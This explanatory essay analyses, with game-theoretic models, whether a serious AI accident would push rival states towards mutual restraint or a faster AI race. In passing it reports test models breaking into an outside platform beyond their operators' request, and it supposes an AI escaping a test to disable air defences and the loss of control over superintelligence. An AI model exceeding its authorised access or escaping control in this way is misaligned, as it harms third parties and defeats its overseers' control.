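# Would a Major AI Accident Slow the Race Between States or Speed It Up?

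## The question and the two games behind it

In an AI race between states, each state develops advanced AI as fast as it can and accepts extra risk to stay ahead or catch up. Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China. The alternative is restraint, in which a state slows or limits development to lower the risk. Restraint is mutual when both rivals do this. Some people who study the race expect a serious AI accident to frighten both states into restraint, while others expect it to intensify the race.

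Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has relayed a blunt version of the hopeful view. He heard it from the head of a leading AI company, whom he did not name. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that the executive considered the scenarios so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* adds the executive's reasoning. He did not think governments would step in before such a disaster, and if they never stepped in, a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow. Russell himself wants governments to act before any disaster happens.

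The story is second-hand and rests on one anonymous person, so it is evidence of little more than what someone in the industry expects. It is also about governments regulating companies. A government can pass a law that binds every company on its territory, but nobody can pass one that binds both the United States and China. Even if governments would regulate their own companies, it takes a separate argument to show that rival governments would hold back together.

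Those who expect the opposite can start from the same disaster. Leaders may blame a rival state if the system came from there, or might have. Officials may fix only the immediate cause, such as a badly protected power grid, and leave in place the competition that produced the risk. Or they may conclude that a careless opponent must not be the first to get a technology this dangerous, and speed up. AI companies already reason in this last way. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, it argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. States could make the same argument against pausing alone.

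Commentators on AI policy have noticed how easily warnings about AI can be used to justify rivalry between states. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), Chatham House urges readers to take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not to use them as an excuse for escalating rivalry with Beijing. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that the company's case about China is about the wrong state having powerful AI, which may be a sound basis for American policy but is not an argument about safety.

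The same simple calculation can lead to both expectations. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) imagines a United States on the verge of building artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers the result, whether a runaway system or Chinese military dominance, as bad as losing control of its own. The United States therefore builds ASI, because holding back carries the higher risk.

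Suppose, with made-up figures, that an accident raises Washington's estimate of the chance of losing control from 10 to 30 per cent. Holding back then becomes the better choice. But if the accident also convinces Washington that Beijing is about to sprint, and the 20 becomes 40, building is again the better choice. The optimist and the pessimist can agree about how frightening the accident was and still disagree about which number it changes more.

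### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The figure for China is the weak point of that sum, because China's decision depends on what it expects from Washington, and Washington's depends on what it expects from China. Two terms from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, recur throughout the literature on AI races. A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as an outcome that arises when each side chooses its best response. It is stable because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

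In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The table ranks the four outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and gives the American rank before the Chinese one.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Racing is better in both columns, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. China faces the same comparison, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which would give them 3 each. Talking does not help much, since each would break a promise of restraint even if it were sure that the other would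 keep its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners that gave the game its name, to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists. RAND, the American research organisation that published Flood's account, has since applied the game to AI in a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

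Opponents of a pause usually reason from this table, explicitly or not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, on an October 2025 open call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute pointed out that shortly after the call appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. On this view, a country that stopped alone would give China the advantage.

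In an assurance game each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races.

| Assurance game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, each state's best choice depends on what its rival does. The United States does better to hold back if China holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to race if China races (2 rather than 1). The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer mutual restraint. It is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, the latter after a situation that Rousseau described. The online glossary *Dictionary :: Games* retells it: two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, and a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a rabbit will probably go hungry.

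Katzke and Futerman use that third name and argue that a race to superintelligence is this kind of game. They say such a race could provoke a war and raises the chance of losing control of the system, and that even if the United States won and kept control, power would be so concentrated at home that American democracy might not survive. A state that recognizes these dangers would not want to race if its rival held back. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed, because the case for racing depends on the same assumptions. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the more pessimistic label, and quotes an advocate of racing who says the winner takes all and "there is no pause button".

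The two tables differ only in the order of a state's top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state most prefers to race while its rival holds back, and mutual restraint comes second. In the assurance game, that order is reversed. To move a state from the first game to the second, an accident therefore has to make it prefer a world in which nobody races to one in which it races alone. The state does not have to like its rival or be willing to lose to it.

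People who write about AI often blur the two games. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* describes the heads of AI companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, and reports in the same passage that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop. Taken literally, that is the preference of a player in an assurance game, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome an agreement that somebody enforced on everyone. The two players behave differently only when nobody enforces the agreement, because the player in an assurance game then keeps it for as long as he trusts the others, while the player in a prisoner's dilemma cheats. Enforcement between states is weak, so this difference matters a great deal there.

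Three other games cover the remaining possibilities. In deadlock, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so they have no reason to agree on restraint. In chicken, a mutual race is the worst outcome for both, and each side wants to race if the other holds back but hold back if the other races. In harmony, each side prefers restraint whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty.

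Optimists expect an accident to move states from the prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game or even harmony. Roussel and colleagues' formal model shifts in the same direction as the perceived harm from catastrophe rises. Pessimists expect states to stay in the prisoner's dilemma, or to slide towards deadlock because the accident has made winning look more valuable.

### Accidents, near-misses and misuse

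A major accident is an unintended event, traced at least in part to an AI system, that causes serious public harm. A near-miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. A warning shot is an accident or near-miss that people regard as evidence of a larger danger to come. Whether an event is a warning shot therefore depends on how people interpret it, and one government can see a warning shot in the same blackout that another considers an engineering fault.

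Some alarming news fits none of the three. Gilman says that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release, because tests had shown it was worryingly good at cyberattacks, and that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The suspension was a precaution based on a test result, and no event had nearly got out of hand, though Russell counted it as a close call.

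The word "Chernobyl" covers a wide range of disasters too. When Gilman asked what an AI Chernobyl might look like, Russell described hackers' tools knocking out a nation's electricity, or shutting down its banks and payments for weeks, and killing people who depend on hospitals and medicine deliveries. He also described an engineered pathogen. By his figures, Chernobyl killed about four thousand people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money, and COVID-19 killed twenty million people and cost sixteen trillion dollars.

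His pathogen would for now require human help, which would make its use deliberate misuse, where a person sets out to do harm and uses AI as the tool. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who used commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromised some 400 million records. The models worked out many of the steps alone, but the attacker got what he wanted. After an attack like this, a government can hunt the culprit, or accuse the state that shelters him, without asking whether its own AI programme is moving too fast. This matters for the hopeful view because the first AI disaster may be deliberate. Russell told the news agency AFP, as Prothom Alo reports, that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk over the next year or two.

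Agents that exceed their instructions during a security test are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, an outside platform that hosts AI models. The operators had asked for hacking, which sounds like misuse, but not for an attack on Hugging Face. If we classify events by whether anyone intended the harm to the party that suffered it, this was an accident. It was hardly a major one, since the direct harm fell on a company and its users. Whether it was a near-miss depends on how much further the agents could have gone.

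The test works because OpenAI knew what it had intended. Suppose the agents had belonged to a military laboratory and had broken into a ministry in a rival state. To the ministry, the intrusion would look just like espionage. It would have only its rival's word that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and could mistake the accident for an attack.

### Three questions to ask of any accident

The key question is whether an accident makes a government prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. A government can be badly frightened and still rank the four outcomes as it did before, if the accident makes all of them look worse by about the same amount. Root (2026), a second RAND author, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But those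 risks only influence leaders who believe in them. In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell lamented that President Trump considers the whole story about AI risk a hoax.

The outcome depends on whether each state knows that the other's payoffs have changed. Suppose that an accident moves both states from the first table to the second, but each believes the other is still in the first. Each then expects its rival to race, and the best response to a racing rival is to race. They end at 2, 2, just as before, even though both governments' preferences have changed. A continued race after a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the disaster left preferences unchanged.

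Two governments that want restraint, and know that the other does too, still have to agree on which systems to limit and how to check on each other. Russell proposes safety conditions that a developer must meet before release, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. A single government could impose these at home, but in an agreement between states each would have to see that the other was applying them. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which on current methods need enormous and visible data centres, though they concede that training spread over many sites would make such a ban harder to check. The kind of accident also matters, because if a small, widely copied model caused the blackout, both governments would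 have a strong reason to act but no large data centre to inspect.

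## How an accident could change what racing is worth

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model how frightened a state would have to be before it preferred mutual restraint to racing alone. Nobody can measure the model's quantities in a real government, so its figures are not forecasts. But they show which beliefs an accident would have to change, and how a change in one belief can cancel a change in another.

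### What goes into the calculation

Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each decides once whether to race or to pause. In the formulas, a state that pauses keeps developing with maximum safety, and one of the two states still wins, although Roussel and colleagues call this a moratorium. If both pause, they compete slowly and safely. A state that races cuts corners, which improves its chance of winning. If it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, with ruinous results for both sides.

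The perceived cost of catastrophe, C, is how bad a state believes uncontrolled AI would be, relative to the value of a safe win. A safe win counts as 1, so a state with a C of 3 thinks losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. The winner's advantage, W, is how much better winning is than losing, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the winner takes everything), so the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. The capability gap is how far the frontrunner, the state ahead in AI, leads the laggard, the state behind. It combines factors such as computing power, research progress and GDP, and a gap of 0 means parity.

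The fourth quantity is technological uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their formulas, however, somebody always builds it. What uncertainty really does there is weaken the link between being ahead and winning. When both states make the same choice,

frontrunner's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ uncertainty))

At parity, each state's chance is 50 per cent. When only one state races, the formula adds 0.15 to its capability, which raises its chance at parity to 82 per cent if uncertainty is 0.1.

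Each state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [(1 − own risk) − own risk × C] + chance of losing × [(1 − rival's risk) × (1 − W) − rival's risk × C]

The risk is 0.15 for a state that races and 0 for a state that pauses. The first bracket covers victory, which is worth 1 if the state keeps control and −C if it does not. The second covers defeat, where the payoff depends on how careful the rival was.

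The 15 per cent is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite data on more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. They also cite earlier surveys that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Those figures are estimates of the danger from advanced AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of the extra danger from racing. It also assumes that a careful project carries no danger.

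### Two equal rivals, before and after

Suppose the two states are at parity, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is 0.1. The paper charts the results but doesn't list the payoffs, so the figures in this and later examples are calculated from its formulas. Before the accident, C is 1.

| Payoff to a state when C = 1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
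| **State races** | 0.57 | 0.28 |

A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70, so its expected payoff is 0.57. Racing is the better choice for each state whether its rival races or pauses, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. An accident then raises C to 3 for both states.

| Payoff to a state when C = 3 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
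|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **State races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Mutual restraint is still worth 0.50, because a state that pauses cannot lose control. The new fear lowers the value only of outcomes in which at least one state races, and the value of racing alone drops from 0.57 to 0.33. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races (−0.03, against −0.19 for pausing), but pausing is now the better response to a rival that pauses, so the race has become an assurance game.

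A state's choice changes at two thresholds. Below the lower one, it races even if its rival pauses, and above the upper one, it pauses even if its rival races.

lower threshold = (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ uncertainty)) × chance of losing − 1

upper threshold = (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15 ÷ uncertainty) − 1) × chance of losing − 1

Each state's chance of losing is its own chance when both make the same choice, so the frontrunner and the laggard each have their own pair of thresholds. The final 1 is subtracted because a winner that loses control forfeits a safe win as well as incurring C. For the two equal rivals, the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, racing is the dominant strategy. Between the thresholds, the states play an assurance game, and above 8.86 each state pauses whatever the other does.

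An accident that raised C from 1 to 1.5 would therefore increase the fear in both governments by half but leave the prisoner's dilemma in place. A further rise to 1.7 would end it. If real governments work at all like this, an accident may change a great deal even though a similar one some years earlier appeared to change nothing.

These thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a state that cuts corners is less sure to win, and the thresholds fall to about 0.76 and 2.16. The two states would then be in an assurance game before the accident, and the same rise in C from 1 to 3 would make both pause even if neither trusted the other.

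An accident may also change estimates of how likely a loss of control is more than estimates of how bad it would be. The model fixes the likelihood of losing control at 15 per cent. Suppose both states conclude that the shortcuts they already take carry a 30 per cent risk, while the speed gained from them stays the same. The thresholds for equal rivals then fall to about 0.29 and 3.06, and a C of 1 is enough for an assurance game. So an accident could change the game without making either state think a catastrophe would be worse.

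### How the same shock can fail

Suppose instead that one state leads by 0.2, with W and uncertainty as before. When C is 1, both race. When the accident raises C to 3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because its lead is larger than the 0.15 the laggard can gain by racing. Even if the laggard races, the frontrunner still has a 62 per cent chance of winning. The laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if it pauses too and a 38 per cent chance if it races. Racing is worth 0.15 to it and pausing 0.12, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

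The shock still lowers the chance that somebody loses control from 15 per cent to just under 6, because the laggard loses control only if it wins. But only the frontrunner holds back, and a real frontrunner that saw its rival catching up could change its mind. The model leaves this out because it stops after a single decision. After a bigger shock, with C above about 3.56, the laggard also prefers to pause because it knows the frontrunner will, and mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium. Two equal rivals reach that point only at 8.86. A clear lead therefore makes restraint more one-sided after a moderate accident, but makes mutual restraint easier to reach after a severe one.

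The second failure happens at parity, when the accident shows the technology's power as well as its danger. Suppose W starts at 0.6 and C at 1. Mutual restraint is worth 0.70 to each state and racing alone 0.65, so this is an assurance game. Then an AI system escapes from a test and disables a large country's air defences within an hour. Both governments become more afraid, and C rises to 1.4. They also conclude that whoever controls such a system could dominate everyone else, and W rises to 1. Mutual restraint is now worth 0.50 and racing alone 0.52, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. With these settings, C has to rise by about 0.26 for every 0.1 that W rises to keep the game as it was.

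*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about warning shots in general. It argues that when the loser of a race gets almost nothing, a higher estimate of the damage hardly relieves the pressure to deploy first. If a state rates its own chances above its rival's, the warning shot speeds up the race. The paper allows an exception for an accident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, by imposing liability on developers or adopting windfall clauses, which oblige a winner to share its gains.

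The formula of Roussel and colleagues gives a similar result if each state believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state puts the risk from its own racing at 5 per cent and the risk from its rival's at 25 per cent, so that the average is still 15 per cent. At parity, with W at 1 and C at 3, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.65 to the state, compared with 0.50 for mutual restraint. Against a racing rival, each further rise in C strengthens the state's case for racing, because the worst outcome is a win by a careless rival. The effect of C reverses in this way whenever a state thinks its own racing is less than about 64 per cent as risky as its rival's. Many governments would readily believe this after an accident in a rival's laboratory.

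### Whether the race is already an assurance game

Katzke and Futerman deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which the discussion so far has assumed in asking whether an accident could end it. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, but their argument requires this reading.) Surprisingly, a state that races alone does hardly better than one in a mutual race, because winning does not remove most of the danger.

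The case for racing assumes that the winner's AI system would give it a decisive military advantage, which means overcoming even a nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. Good security does not solve this problem, because a rival that cannot keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to attack. The same assumption makes losing control worse, since a system that can defeat a superpower can also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think it also makes losing control more likely, because only a very sudden jump in capability would give one state such a lead, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

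*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) moves from one game towards the other in steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. The paper starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing have in mind, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

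First they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. If racing doubles the speed of progress, for example, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. Even if the technical problem of control were solved, there would still be a danger of a preventive war or of a small group seizing power. With this change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that races alone still gets 4.

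In the second step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that being first would bring lasting dominance. A state might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres long before that. Racing alone is now only as good as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct only because of the tie. Racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. They suggest that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance, which would break the tie in favour of restraint, and they caution readers against putting much weight on the exact numbers.

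The danger has surprisingly little effect in these tables because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract it only from the payoffs for a mutual race, although a state racing alone can also lose control of its system. Roussel and colleagues include the risk of racing alone, so a rise in C can change the game by itself in their model.

If the race is already an assurance game, an accident only has to correct states' mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, not change the payoffs themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish states' actual incentives from their perceived ones, and are more confident that racing changes the perceived ones. A state that races may convince its rival that it must race too. In 2025 they argued that there was no real race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between countries. On their account,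 a state that feared a race could start one by racing. They leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

On this view, governments would not need to wait for a disaster, because good research or a frank exchange of intelligence could correct the same mistake. But accidents can also mislead. If operators shut down a runaway system within a day, officials may conclude that control is easier than they had feared.

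Roussel and colleagues are inconsistent about whether payoffs are real or perceived. In their model, they treat C as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. But when they ask whether a moratorium is becoming more likely, they treat C as a perception and argue that it is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; a YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction; and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit.

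This shows that more people are worried, but not that C has risen, because C measures the catastrophe relative to the prize. If governments also now think winning is worth more, C may have stayed the same or even fallen.

Differing beliefs also matter a great deal in the paper's own formulas, because an accident that frightens only one of the two governments can leave both of them racing. Suppose the two rivals are again equal, and the accident raises C to 3 in Washington while it stays at 1 in Beijing. China then races whatever the United States does. If Washington knows this, it races too, because it prefers a mutual race at −0.03 to pausing alone at −0.19.

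### The two RAND models

Abraham and colleagues do not commit themselves to either game. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c. When one accelerates alone, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first anyway. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

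(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in an assurance game, which they call a coordination game, if c is the larger. The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose.

Roussel and colleagues make the same comparison at their lower threshold. With their figures for two equal rivals (x = 0.18 and A − B = 1), RAND's formula has racing dominate until c reaches 0.32. In their own model, when C is 1.59, a lone racer's expected loss from catastrophe, including the forfeited win, is also 0.32. So the two groups agree about when fear makes mutual restraint possible.

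The two models differ on what happens beyond that. In RAND's model, the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore adds no danger by joining in, and it always does, however large c is. In the other model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning, and if it wins, nobody loses control. A state that fears loss of control enough is therefore better off pausing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result would change if two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one.

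They also describe how an accident could slow the race without making governments fear a catastrophe. Faster development could cause minor accidents, which could provoke a public backlash, and the backlash could stall development and reduce the advantage of being first. This would happen only in a country whose public can obstruct an AI programme, so it might slow one rival much more than the other.

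Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until one reaches AGI, so what they earn from ordinary AI products in the meantime also matters. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, the net temptation to race for it counts only about a ninth as much as those interim earnings. If the chance is 50 per cent, the two count equally. An accident that makes hastily built products harder to sell therefore encourages restraint most when AGI seems far off, and less if the accident also convinces governments that AGI is close.

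Root is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his 2026 model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds three complications that each make the competition worse: destabilizing "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Only the cumulative risks he adds last favour cooperation, by which he means an effort to stop the technology from spreading. An accident could push the two countries toward cooperation if officials take it as evidence of misalignment, or make the competition worse if they take it as an early sign of a wonder weapon.

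### The assumptions behind the disagreement

These models differ in what they assume happens if both states hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that nobody then builds superintelligence. Under that assumption, the race becomes an assurance game when the probability of doom reaches 1 ÷ (1 + R), where R is the loss from doom divided by the gain from winning. The threshold is 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times the gain.

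| Model | If both hold back | Racing stops being dominant when | Does fear alone make a state hold back against a racing rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | One side still wins, safely | C passes 1.59 (at parity, W = 1) | Yes, once C passes 8.86 |
| Abraham and colleagues | One side still wins, without the cost c | c exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone | No |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | Doom is more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good (at a 15 per cent risk) | Only if doom is certain |
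| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | It already has | No |

The 1.59 and the 5.7 are not directly comparable, because zero means total defeat on the first scale and a world without superintelligence on the second. An accident that makes defeat look worse weakens an agreement to go slowly, because a state can keep its word and still lose. States that keep an agreement to stop cannot lose to one another, so the same accident does not change their preference for mutual restraint, although it does make being cheated worse.

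The models also depend on how much leaders think victory is worth. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about using AI chips to enforce agreements, estimates that winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperating if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. If they mainly wanted to keep what they had, the figure would be close to 1. The paper considers 1.5 or less reasonable. At 1.5, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state would need about a 75 per cent chance of victory before breaking an agreement made sense. If winning were worth 10 times as much as cooperating, by the same arithmetic, an 11 per cent chance would be enough.

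In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if victory is worth 1.5 times as much as sharing to two equal rivals, W is about 0.67 and the lower threshold for C is about 0.73. A fairly modest accident could then make mutual restraint the preferred outcome. The model cannot represent a ratio above 2 for equal rivals, because mutual restraint always leaves each state at least an even chance of the whole prize. If a leader believes that victory is worth ten times as much as sharing the world with a rival, the accident would have to be far more frightening than the thresholds suggest.

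## Why states can still race when both prefer restraint

Even if an accident moves both governments into an assurance game, both racing is still one of the game's two equilibria. Which one they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to hold back.

### How much trust restraint requires

The trust threshold is how probable a state must think its rival's restraint before its own restraint is the better choice. It follows from the four payoffs. If the rival holds back, a state that also holds back gets the payoff for mutual restraint instead of the payoff for racing alone, and the difference is its gain from restraint. If the rival races, a state that holds back gets the payoff for pausing alone instead of the payoff for a mutual race, and the difference is its loss. When p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice if

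p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

which means that

trust threshold = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

In the ranked table for the assurance game, the gain and the loss are both 1, so the threshold is 50 per cent. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, the gain is 8 and the loss is 1, so the threshold is only 11 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues say that diplomatic trust decides the outcome in this kind of game, but they do not calculate how much trust a state needs. The amount follows from their payoff formula. The table again assumes two equal rivals, a winner who takes everything and an uncertainty of 0.1.

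| Perceived cost of catastrophe (C) | Gain if the rival holds back | Loss if the rival races | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 20% |

When C is 1.7, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but a state would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. As C rises further, the confidence it needs falls quickly. This is mainly because a worse accident greatly increases the gain from holding back when the rival does, while the loss from holding back when the rival races stays nearly the same.

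An accident that lowers the threshold for restraint will not stop a state from racing if the state's trust in its rival falls below the new threshold. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing will hold back. If an accident raises C from 2 to 3, Washington switches from racing to restraint with no increase in trust. But if the accident happened in a Chinese laboratory and Beijing concealed it for a week, Washington's estimate might drop to 15 per cent, and it would then keep racing even if C had risen to 5.

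The laggard may also need much more trust than the frontrunner. If the frontrunner leads by 0.1 and C is 3, the formula gives a threshold of 17 per cent for the frontrunner and 86 per cent for the laggard. Both would prefer mutual restraint, but the laggard gains very little by holding back because racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent.

### Why frightened states distrust each other

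In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explains why a hunter might leave a stag hunt even though he likes stag best. He might not understand the situation, be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or fear that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that fear makes things worse because it gives the others a reason to expect him to leave. Similarly, a minister who declares after an AI accident that Beijing will never slow down gives Beijing a reason to expect the minister's own country to keep racing.

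Sometimes officials do not consider mutual restraint. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build.

States face two further difficulties that hunters do not. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government that trusts its present rival still has to worry about the next one. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also make other states less secure, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. Similarly, a state could respond to an AI accident by building more capable systems to defend its networks against runaway agents.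 It may sincerely be acting on the lesson of the accident, but its rival will see an AI programme speeding up.

Officials who know their own motives are defensive find it hard to believe that anyone else doubts them. When the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression.

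Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before deciding whether to trust it. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued along these lines that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead. When C is 3, cutting the loss from being cheated from 0.16 to 0.04 lowers the trust threshold from 48 to 19 per cent, about as much as an accident that raised C to 5 would. A nuclear deterrent that the rival's AI could not defeat might have that effect without a disaster.

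Inspection gives a state grounds to trust its rival and early warning if the rival cheats. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before it risks more. But he warns that a state can seem too eager. If the rival believes that a frightened government has no choice but to cooperate, the rival can threaten to race unless it gets something extra.

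### What a state can do to be believed

A promise of restraint is weak evidence, since a state that planned to race alone would make the same promise. It would be less willing to do something that spoiled its plan. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

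Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a two-round version of Kydd's model with small sums of money. In the second round, a "benign" player had the preferences of an assurance game, earning 1 dollar if both cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing for cooperating with a partner who cheated. A "hostile" player earned 67 cents if both cooperated and 1 dollar for cheating a cooperative partner, as in a prisoner's dilemma, with the other amounts unchanged. The first round used the same amounts multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2. Players knew their own type, but only the odds that the other player was benign.

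Suppose there is a one in three chance that the partner is benign. A hostile player who pretends to be benign in the first round, at full stakes, gives up 33 cents whatever the partner does. If the partner is benign and believes the pretence, the hostile player earns an extra 67 cents in the second round. This happens only a third of the time, so the average gain is 22 cents, less than the 33 cents given up. If the first-round stakes are only 0.4 of the full amount, pretending costs 13 cents and is worthwhile. For a benign player, cooperating at full stakes brings an average gain of 33 cents over the two rounds against an average loss of 22 cents. If the first-round stakes are doubled, the gain and loss are equal, and above that cooperating is too risky.

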